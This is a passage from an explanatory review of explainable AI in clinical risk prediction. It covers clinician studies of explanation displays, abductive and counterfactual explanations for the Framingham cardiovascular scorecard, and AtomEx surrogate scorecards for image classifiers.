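| Display | Preferred by | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians preferred the heatmap to the other displays but understood it least. The article suggests that they liked seeing the measurements and contributions in a single view, without having to compare two charts. This advantage might grow with practice, since the survey tested comprehension after only a brief exposure. But if a unit adopted the heatmap because clinicians preferred it, its staff would at first misread it about a quarter of the time.

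Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Eleven had used decision support, none of it driven by AI. Simple rule-based scores were still common in their units, and many of the clinicians thought the current systems needed further development.

The interviewers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition triggers the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the other method did not list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

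The clinicians were not very concerned about these disagreements. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, since it was up to the staff to work out what was wrong. Several pointed out that doctors often reach the same decision for different reasons. They worried more about false alarms, which lead staff to ignore a system.

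Rahman and colleagues used only patients for whom the alert was correct, to test whether a bad explanation would lead people to reject a good prediction. The design suits that question, but it can't show how the same clinicians would react to a false alert with a plausible explanation, which is the more dangerous combination. The clinicians said accuracy mattered most, but nobody tested whether they could recognise an inaccurate alert.

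Some of their other requests apply to any risk tool. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. The glaucoma card's coloured bands met part of the first request, but the card didn't give a probability or a margin of error.

### Liking an explanation and deciding better

Rago and colleagues mention an experiment with intensive care doctors that found no correlation between how well they felt they understood an explanation and how much it influenced their decisions. The intubation survey suggests something similar about preference and comprehension. Researchers therefore have to measure decisions directly, and studies that do so have had mixed results.

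In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. Most of these studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they used the system, or made similar comparisons. In one, accuracy in a neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI whose output included explanations, but the gain may have come from the prediction, as most of the optometrists' gain did. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same prediction without an explanation.

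HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia compared several forms of explanation in skin diagnosis and found that their benefits and risks depended on the user's expertise. The trade site DHInsights reports that clinicians improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model explained it. The difference was not significant, so the written explanation may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

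Text can also persuade people to follow wrong predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI more often when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. Other written explanations have improved decisions, including step-by-step reasoning that radiologists could check against a scan. So the public's preference for text in the QCancer experiment is weak evidence about whether text would lead them to a better decision.

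*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure with the help of a biased AI. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the AI gave explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

### What carries over to scorecards

The four main studies in this section differ from the glaucoma experiment on the points that matter most for judging a scorecard:

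| Study | Points table shown | Decisions scored against a correct answer | AI ever wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCancer explanations | No | No, participants made no referral decisions | Unknown, because the patients were invented and had no outcome |
| Clinical explanations for surgeons | No | None reported in the abstract, which covers acceptance | None reported in the abstract |
| Intubation displays | No | No, only comprehension questions | None reported |
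| Intensive care interviews | No | No | No, the researchers chose correct alerts |
| Glaucoma card | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one patient in five |

None of the first four studies can show whether a scorecard is better or worse than SHAP. A points table and a SHAP chart can be nearly the same thing, so clinicians' dislike of SHAP charts would not by itself justify replacing them with points tables. If a scorecard makes the prediction and SHAP explains it on the log-odds scale, the bar for each item is the patient's points minus the average points for that item, apart from a change of units. The QCancer charts showed changes in probability instead, which may explain some of the difficulty people had with them.

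The closest evidence is the earlier QCancer experiment, in which GPs saw a chart of the weights behind each prediction and were no more willing to use the advice. This counts somewhat against the idea that doctors will adopt a model once they can see its coefficients. However, the chart accompanied a percentage that a computer had already calculated, whereas a doctor with a points table can add up the points herself and see how far the patient is from the next band.

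The result most likely to carry over to scorecards is that people can feel they understand an explanation and still do poorly when tested on it. People can usually find the item with the most points, just as they found the longest bar, and may conclude that they understand the card even if they don't know how a point changes the risk. Even the developers of the urinary infection card misjudged what a 32-point difference meant, so medical students and patients could easily make similar mistakes. A researcher could check by giving people two totals and asking how the risks compare.

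The QCancer results also suggest trying sentences on cards that patients fill in at home, such as the diabetes card based on body measurements, because members of the public felt they understood text better than a chart of the same numbers. The sentence would need to give the risk with and without the item, since a statement like "increased this risk by 30.793%" is too easy to misread. For Joyce, the sentence could say that her risk is about 32 in 100 and would be about 1 in 100 if she had no trouble swallowing.

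## Explaining the Framingham score by reasons and counterfactuals

A points table shows how a patient reached a total, but not which measurements were enough to put the patient in a risk category. Doctors usually act on the category. A patient just above a threshold could leave the category by changing a single item, while one far above it could improve on several and stay. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (Bezerra, Viana and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for the Framingham score, a widely used scorecard for the risk of heart disease and stroke. The program finds which measurements were enough to put a patient in a category and which changes would move the patient out of it.

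### The Framingham score

The score comes from the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948. *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (2008) presents the version that Bezerra and colleagues used. Its data cover 8,491 participants aged 30 to 74 who had no cardiovascular disease at the start. Over 12 years, 1,174 of them had a first cardiovascular event, such as a stroke or heart failure. The researchers fitted separate regressions for men (c-index 0.76) and women (c-index 0.79) and turned the coefficients into points.

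MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, describes Framingham as largely superseded in current guidelines. But the Government of British Columbia's *Cardiovascular Disease* guideline still recommends it, and South African clinics use the points below, from the South African Department of Health's *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (2026):

| Item | Points for men |
|---|---|
| Age | 30–34: 0; 35–39: 2; 40–44: 5; 45–49: 6; 50–54: 8; 55–59: 10; 60–64: 11; 65–69: 12; 70–74: 14; 75 or over: 15 |
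| Total cholesterol (mmol/L) | under 4.1: 0; to 5.19: 1; to 6.19: 2; to 7.2: 3; above: 4 |
| HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | under 0.9: 2; to 1.19: 1; to 1.29: 0; to 1.49: −1; above: −2 |
| Systolic blood pressure, no tablets | under 120: −2; 120–129: 0; 130–139: 1; 140–159: 2; 160 or over: 3 |
| Systolic blood pressure, on tablets | under 120: 0; 120–129: 2; 130–139: 3; 140–159: 4; 160 or over: 5 |
| Smoker | 4 |
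| Diabetes | 3 |

Each point raises the ten-year risk by nearly a fifth. Bezerra and colleagues call a risk below 6% low, which for a man means 7 points or fewer. A man with 8 to 14 points is at moderate risk. A man with 15 points has a risk of 21.6% and is in the high category, which starts at 20%. Women are scored differently and need 18 points for the high category.

### Reasons for a category

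An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a patient that fixes the category whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any one of them were missing. Bezerra and colleagues' example is a man of 70 with diabetes who neither smokes nor takes blood pressure tablets. His age gives him 14 points, and his total is 26:

| Item | Value | Points | Lowest possible points | Difference |
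|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 170 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Total cholesterol | 7.3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.8 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Diabetes | Yes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Smoking | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, with age** | | 26 | 10 | 16 |

A man of 70 scores at least 10 points. This man's blood pressure raises that minimum by 5, to 15, the threshold for high risk. His sex, age and blood pressure are therefore an abductive explanation, and a doctor could classify him as high risk without waiting for his cholesterol results. His total cholesterol gives him more points than his blood pressure does but raises the minimum by less, because an excellent blood pressure would have taken 2 points off, while an excellent total cholesterol would have scored zero.

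The program instead returned age, blood pressure and diabetes. It treats sex as one more fact that might have been different. A 70-year-old woman with the same blood pressure and diabetes has at least 18 points, the minimum for the high category, so diabetes can replace sex in the explanation, as could either cholesterol result. Bezerra and colleagues argue from this example that the items with the most points aren't always the most important. This holds for blood pressure, which is in every three-fact explanation for this patient, but the choice of diabetes over total cholesterol was arbitrary.

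The choice of facts in the explanation probably depended on the order in which the program tried removing them. The program encodes the points table as logical rules and removes one fact at a time. After each removal, a solver called Z3 looks for any person who shares the remaining facts but falls in another category. If no such person exists, the fact was redundant and stays out. The final set has no redundant facts, but it may not be the shortest possible. For this patient, the program could also have ended with four facts: his sex, his age and both cholesterol results.

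### Counterfactuals for the same patient

To reach the moderate category, the man has to lose 12 of his 26 points. He can lose at most 16, but only 11 without lowering his blood pressure, so every counterfactual for him includes lower blood pressure. Even if he loses all 5 blood pressure points, he needs to lose 7 more, which takes two of the other three items (total cholesterol, HDL and diabetes). If he can't reverse his diabetes, he has to improve both cholesterol results and bring his blood pressure from 170 to below 120.

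He would also have to get his blood pressure below 120 without tablets. A man on blood pressure tablets scores 0 for that reading instead of −2, which would leave this patient at 15 points even with perfect cholesterol.

Bezerra and colleagues' program lists the items to change but not the values they need to reach, which the researchers leave for future work. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls such a list a contrastive explanation, because the list shows only that some new values of these items would change the category. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as one that also gives the new values and the facts that must stay the same, which together guarantee the change.

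Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that every abductive explanation (a minimal set of items whose values guarantee the category) shares at least one item with every contrastive explanation (a minimal set of items that can alter the category if changed). So if changing one item alone can alter the category, that item must appear in every abductive explanation.

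### Long reasons and short counterfactuals

Bezerra and colleagues ran the program on all 22,000 combinations of ranges in the men's and women's tables, but computed counterfactuals only for those at moderate or high risk.

| Number of items | Abductive explanations | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 47.2% |
| 2 | – | 35.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 0.5% |
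| 6 | 36.0% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 16.1% | – |
| 8 | 0.7% | – |

They report that nearly 77% of the abductive explanations have five or more items, though their figures add up to 77.9%. More than 80% of the counterfactuals change one or two items.

An abductive explanation is longer because it has to hold for every possible value of the items it leaves out, while a counterfactual only has to find one way across the threshold. The difference is greatest for patients close to a threshold. Suppose a man of 55 takes blood pressure tablets and has a systolic pressure of 146, a total cholesterol of 5.0, an HDL of 1.25, no diabetes and no smoking habit, which gives him exactly 15 points. A lower pressure, a better result on either cholesterol test or a "no" for tablets would each put him in the moderate category, so he has four single-item counterfactuals. A younger man or a woman with the same results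 would also be at moderate risk. His only abductive explanation therefore has to include his age, sex, tablets, systolic pressure, total cholesterol and HDL.

A doctor who doubts a measurement, or doesn't have it yet, can use an abductive explanation to check whether it could affect the patient's risk category. A counterfactual explanation is more useful to a patient who asks what would have to be different for their category to change.

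The percentages describe the points table rather than real patients, because half of the 22,000 invented people smoke and half have diabetes. They also depend on the order in which the program checks the items. It keeps each item unchanged if it can, so the items it checks first seldom appear in the counterfactual. This may partly explain why blood pressure appears in 43.7% of the counterfactuals and smoking in only 12.9%.

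The six-item counterfactuals are probably not counterfactuals. A man of 65 or over has at least 8 points whatever he changes, so he can't reach the low category. The men's table has 160 combinations in which such a man is at moderate risk. That is 0.84% of the roughly 19,050 combinations at moderate or high risk, exactly the share that Bezerra and colleagues report for six items. When no change would work, the program seems to list everything it regards as changeable, including diabetes. A patient given this list would think he could reach the low category by changing all six items.

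Bezerra and colleagues write that their results improve clinicians' trust, but they tested the program only on these combinations and not with clinicians.

### Why exact counterfactuals are easy on a scorecard

Binning leaves only a few possible values for each item. For a man of a given age, the Framingham table has 1,000 combinations of everything else, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Scorecards with more items can have far too many combinations to check one by one. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (Navas-Palencia, 2021) presents a more efficient search method for loan scorecards.

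His method uses a yes-or-no variable for each bin to record whether the applicant moves into it. The new total is a simple sum, so standard optimisation software can find the best set of moves or prove that none exists. The developer limits the number of changes and holds fixed any items that the applicant can't alter, such as age. The software searches for values close to the applicant's own and penalises combinations that are unusual in the data.

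Navas-Palencia tried this on the HELOC data with a card of 12 items. One applicant had an estimated 74% risk of default. If the share of accounts on which the applicant had never fallen behind rose from 83% to at least 97.5%, the estimated risk would fall to 48%, low enough for approval. The search took 0.3 seconds. When he allowed four changes, the answer included raising credit use from 28% of the limits to between 31.5% and 37.5%, which would be strange advice for a loan applicant. The penalty for unusual combinations probably caused this.

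### Lowering the score without lowering the risk

Like the points for low spending on the urinary infection card, the Framingham points reflect which people fell ill, not what caused their illness. At every level of blood pressure, a man taking blood pressure tablets scores 2 points more than an untreated man. Treatment appears in 31.3% of Bezerra and colleagues' counterfactuals, and the treatment change that lowers the score is stopping the tablets.

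Therapeutics Initiative's *Therapeutics Letter 63*, from a Canadian group that reviews evidence on drugs, discusses a man of 55 with a systolic pressure of 146 and no treatment. He has the same cholesterol values as the man with 15 points above, so the card shows what happens when he starts tablets:

| Systolic pressure | Tablets | Points | Ten-year risk on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | No | 13 | 15.6% |
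| 136 | No | 12 | 13.2% |
| 136 | Yes | 14 | 18.4% |
| 146 | Yes | 15 | 21.6% |

If the tablets work and his pressure falls to 136, his risk on the card rises from 15.6% to 18.4%. In trials, however, the drugs reduced strokes and heart attacks by about 31% over five years. Therapeutics Initiative applies that figure to his five-year risk of 8% and expects a fall of about 2.4 percentage points. Entering a pressure of 136 in the Framingham formula, with no change in treatment, gives a fall of only 1 percentage point. Both methods extrapolate from the evidence, as Therapeutics Initiative notes, but the first is based on what happened to people who took the drugs.

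Other risk models have the same problem. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) entered a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs into PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk. Her predicted risk was 11%, and it fell to 8% when they changed the entry for the drugs to "no". This is probably because doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises risk and isn't an input to the model.

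With smoking and cholesterol, the predicted risk at least changes in the right direction, but the size of the change may be wrong. *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 453,451 people in the PREDICT study. Changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker" in the model lowered the median risk among smokers from 3.9% to 2.5%, while a method designed to estimate the effect of quitting gave 2.8%. For people with high cholesterol, entering a better value in the model lowered the median risk from 3.1% to 2.2%, while one causal estimate was 2.8%. The causal methods also disagreed with one another, and their estimates of the risk after a reduction in blood pressure ranged from 3.2% to 4.5%, down from 4.9%.

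A counterfactual can give the correct new Framingham score after a change in a risk factor but the wrong estimate of how that change would affect the patient's actual risk. A doctor who wants to know what a treatment would achieve can take the patient's starting risk from the scorecard, but should take the treatment's effect from trials where they exist.

### Changes next to a bin edge

Some counterfactuals hold only by a narrow margin. The man with 15 points moves to the moderate category if his systolic pressure falls from 146 to 139, but returns to the high category if the next reading is 140. At 60 he will gain a point for age, and 139 will no longer be enough. The step from 15 points to 14 lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the score. The Government of British Columbia warns that such scores are accurate only to within several points.

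*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that a counterfactual guarantees less than people assume. In its example, a bank refuses a loan and advises the applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She assumes that an even higher balance would also work, and that the advice will still be valid in two years, when she has saved the money and is two years older. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false. Günther and colleagues want the explanation's provider to check them and to state the range within which the advice holds.

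On the Framingham table, a lower blood pressure never adds points, so the man's score won't rise if he lowers his pressure further than the counterfactual requires. How long the counterfactual stays valid depends on his other items, which a developer can check by adding up points. A note for him could say that a pressure below 140 on his current tablets will put him in the moderate category as long as he is under 60, doesn't smoke or develop diabetes, and keeps his total cholesterol below 5.2 and his HDL at 1.2 or more. A target below 130 would leave him one point to spare. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether notes like this prevent misunderstandings.

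## A scorecard that imitates an image classifier

The program for the Framingham score could guarantee its explanations because the points table is the whole model. A neural network that classifies images has no such table. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for building one for an existing network. The scorecard imitates a single yes-or-no decision of the network, such as whether a photo shows a school bus. The network still makes the decision, so the card is a post-hoc explanation. A reader can check its sums as easily as on any other scorecard, but correct sums don't show how the network reached its answer.

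### From a photo to components

The main experiments use a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into small patches and computes a long list of numbers to describe each one. The researchers took one that had already learned to sort photos into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection, and left it unchanged. They then made a card for one category at a time:

1. The program runs the network on 16 slightly shifted copies of a photo and collects the descriptions from just before its last stage. This gives a grid of 56 by 56 points, each with its own description.
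2. It compares each point with 20 reference descriptions and assigns it to the closest. All the points with the same assignment form a component, such as the wheels. Ten of the 20 components can count as evidence, and the other ten absorb background.
3. To learn useful reference descriptions, the program trains a small helper network alongside them. The helper sees only the map of components, never the photo, and has to reproduce the large network's yes or no. A penalty on long boundaries keeps the components compact.
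4. The program then freezes the components and replaces the helper with a scorecard. A component earns its points if it covers more than a set share of the image. A logistic regression determines the points, which the program rounds to whole numbers, and a separate set of images determines the total needed.

The program isn't told what parts such as wheels are. The researchers name its components after looking at examples, and the names can mislead. The beagle card's "top of the head" component covers almost none of a photo of a black dog, even though the dog's head is in the picture. The components also vary between training runs. One run produced a separate component for a beagle's muzzle, and another produced nothing similar.

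### The school-bus card

The school-bus card has six components, and an image needs 5 points. The researchers' example of a school bus earns 14 of the possible 18. The table shows the points for three other vehicles, all of which the network rejects:

| Component | Points | Ambulance | Minibus | Fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof signs and lights | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows of windows | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
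| Yellow panels | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dark glass | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Road under the bus | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 18 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The ambulance has some dark glass, but too little to count. Wheels appear in 78% of the test photos of other road vehicles and yellow panels in only 11%, so it makes sense that yellow panels get more points. The card wrongly accepts the fire engine, and it accepted 12 of 50 such vehicles that the network rejected. It would accept a vehicle without any of the three 4-point components, because wheels, dark glass and road add up to 6 points.

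The points are rounded log-odds, so each one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. These are the odds that the network will answer yes, not that the photo shows a bus, and they apply to data where the yes and no answers carry equal weight.

### Agreement with the network

Tredowicz and colleagues measure fidelity by averaging how often the card accepts the images that the network accepts and how often it rejects those that the network rejects. The overall agreement rate would be misleading, because the network accepted only 56 of the 4,158 test images as school buses. A card that rejected everything would agree with the network 98.7% of the time, but its fidelity would be 50%.

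Across twenty randomly drawn categories, with three cards for each, the cards averaged 98.4% fidelity, compared with 98.9% for the helper network. Nearly all the cards had four to six components. This is impressive for such short tables, but the test was easy because most of the images were unrelated to the category. Even cards with a single component reached 97.6%.

The researchers also tested the cards on the five categories that the network treats as most similar to each target. For beagles, these were three kinds of hound, the Pembroke corgi and the basenji.

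| Target | Card, ordinary test | Helper, similar categories | Card, similar categories | Two-sided card, similar categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 98.6% | 67% | 58% | 66% |
| School bus | 99.6% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Average of the twenty | 98.4% | 82% | 80% | 81% |

The article's main text gives the helper's 67% and 85% as the fidelity on similar categories, but the cards did worse. The beagle card accepted about five in six of the similar dogs that the network had rejected. The card never subtracts points, so a foxhound that gets points for the top of its head (5) and its ears (2) passes the 6-point threshold for a beagle.

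A two-sided card deducts points for components that are typical of other categories. For beagles, this raised the share of similar dogs the card correctly rejected from 16% to 31%. But two-sided cards are harder to read. Most have eight components, and five of the nine cards made for the main categories accept an image on which no component counts.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows why a high average can hide such failures. The overall error averages the errors in different regions, weighted by the number of test cases in each, so a small region of hard cases has little effect on it. In an artificial example, simple models imitated a network around a chosen case, and their average squared error was twice as high close to that case as over the whole neighbourhood. In a clinic, doctors most need explanations for patients near the boundary between yes and no.

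The card and the network may respond differently to changes in a photo even when they agree on the original. The researchers replaced one component at a time with part of another photo, which changed the network's answer in 8.1% of the edits to beagle photos and 6.5% of the edits to bus photos. The card followed only 2.4% of those changes for beagles and 10.1% for buses, because the typical beagle or bus has 6 or 7 points more than it needs and losing one component seldom changes the card's answer. Pasting a piece of a bus into another photo changed the card's answer 14.1% of the time and the network's 0.2%. A counterfactual that is correct for the card can therefore be wrong for the network.

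### Chest X-rays and newborn hearts

The researchers also made cards for two networks that read chest X-rays. Medical_MAE learned to recognise findings from labelled X-rays, while BiomedCLIP, a more general model, compares an X-ray with a written description. The cards covered two findings, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and edema (fluid in the lungs). The program learned from about 12,000 X-rays, and the researchers tested the cards on 413 others.

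On a chest X-ray, healthy tissue is evidence too. The researchers therefore made one card that counts signs of the finding and another that counts normal-looking lung and reports the finding unless the points reach a set total. For effusion in Medical_MAE, the first has three or four components where fluid collects and needs 4 points. The card for normal lung has six or seven components and needs 6 to 8. The table gives their fidelity, along with that of a two-sided card:

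| Network and finding | Helper | Card for the finding | Card for normal lung | Two-sided card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical_MAE, effusion | 94.3% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| Medical_MAE, edema | 94.9% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| BiomedCLIP, effusion | 89.1% | 86.4% | 84.3% | 87.2% |
| BiomedCLIP, edema | 87.6% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

Two-sided cards helped with BiomedCLIP but not with effusion in Medical_MAE, where both simple cards did better. The cards match the networks less closely than the photo cards do on the ordinary test. These figures measure only agreement with the network, not how often a card gives the right diagnosis.

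Radiologists had outlined the affected areas on many of the test images. For effusion in Medical_MAE, only about a quarter of the area that the components marked as evidence lay inside the outlines. The components still overlapped the outlines much more than a box of the same size in the middle of the image did. For edema, the components did no better than the box.

An X-ray test was more encouraging for medical use. When the researchers replaced parts of X-rays that showed a finding, the helper followed 72% of the changes in Medical_MAE's answer for effusion and 59% for edema, compared with 2% to 4% in the photo experiments. They did not report the same test for the cards.

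The experiments on heart ultrasound videos of newborns show that a card can get the direction of an effect wrong. Several cards give points towards a heart defect for colour Doppler, the red and blue overlay that shows blood flow. When the researchers blacked out the overlay, support for a defect fell in 94% of the samples for one of the four networks, as expected from its card. For two others whose cards also give points for Doppler, support rose on average. The networks respond to the direction of the flow, which the colours indicate, but a component that can only add points can't represent direction.

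A pediatric cardiologist who examined one of the cards found that its components covered most of the defect. But in another newborn's image, neither the components nor three other explanation methods marked a hole between the heart's chambers that most clinicians would recognise immediately.

### Predicting the network from its card

Tredowicz and colleagues ran an online study with 30 volunteers to see whether people could learn a network's rule from its card. For each of three categories (prairie chicken, beagle and school bus), the volunteers studied the card and six solved examples, then predicted whether the network would answer yes or no for eight new photos. The form never named the category. Someone who applied the cards perfectly would have matched the network on 21 of the 24 photos, or 87.5%.

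| Photos | Number | Volunteers who matched the network |
|---|---|---|
| Target category | 9 | 79.3% |
| Look-alike that the network accepts | 3 | 63.3% |
| Look-alike that only the card accepts | 3 | 30.0% |
| Look-alike that both reject | 6 | 53.3% |
| Other object of the same kind that both reject | 3 | 45.6% |
| All | 24 | 60.4% |

Overall, the volunteers did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but far worse than they could have done using the cards. On the three photos where the card mispredicted the network's output, 70% of the answers were yes. The researchers conclude that people followed the card, which is probably part of the explanation. But the volunteers also answered yes to about half of the photos that both the card and the network rejected, so some of the 70% reflects a general tendency to say yes.

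The study had no group that saw the solved examples without the card. Volunteers could have worked out from the examples that the category was beagles and then answered yes to anything that looked like one. This would also explain why they did best on the target category. Using the card properly would also have been hard, because some components need to cover less than 1% of the image, which few people could judge by eye.

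### A card that stands in for another model

Suppose a hospital's network reads chest X-rays and the screen shows an effusion card beside each result. At a fidelity of about 94%, the card and the network would disagree on roughly one X-ray in 16. In those cases, a clinician who saw only the card would be reading reasons for a decision the network had not made. The software has both answers, so it could at least warn the clinician when they differ.

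Agreement between the scorecard and the network doesn't show that they reach their answers for the same reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple imitation of COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. The imitation used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A clinician could similarly assume that the network uses a component because it appears on an X-ray card. A clinician who had already anchored on the network's answer would have little reason to question a card that supported it.

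Tredowicz and colleagues call their cards "surrogate explanations, not verified causal accounts" and write that the results don't show that a card recovers how the network works, or that people can learn the rule unaided. They regard a rule that people can inspect as a step towards human learning, not as evidence of it.

Rudin's general objection is that an imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building a model that people can read instead. This is good advice for risk models that use a table of measurements. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained several kinds of model to predict death or disability after a stroke. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.794, and the neural networks had 0.791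 and 0.789 on the two outcomes, so a hospital would gain no accuracy by choosing a neural network and then explaining it.

Formulas that closely imitated these models were also long. A language model wrote formulas that reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds but had a median of 128 terms. An analyst's 42-term formula reproduced 95.9%. The language model's formulas were least accurate for the neural networks, with an average error of 0.27 in the log-odds, which corresponds to odds about 30% too high or too low.

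A readable model is harder to build for images, although Rudin believes it is possible. A hospital could also let the AtomEx card make the decision. The points would then be the actual reasons for the result, and disagreement with the network would no longer matter. The hospital would have to test the card against confirmed diagnoses, because fidelity is a poor measure of accuracy. If the network is right for 90 X-rays in 100 and the card agrees with it on 94, the card could be right for anywhere from 84 to 96. Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that close imitations of neural networks sometimes predicted real outcomes worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data.

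On the diabetes card, a clinician can look up the HbA1c result and repeat the test if she doubts it. On an AtomEx card, she can check only part of the calculation. She can compare the marked region with the X-ray and add up the points, but a neural network still decides which parts of the image belong to each component.
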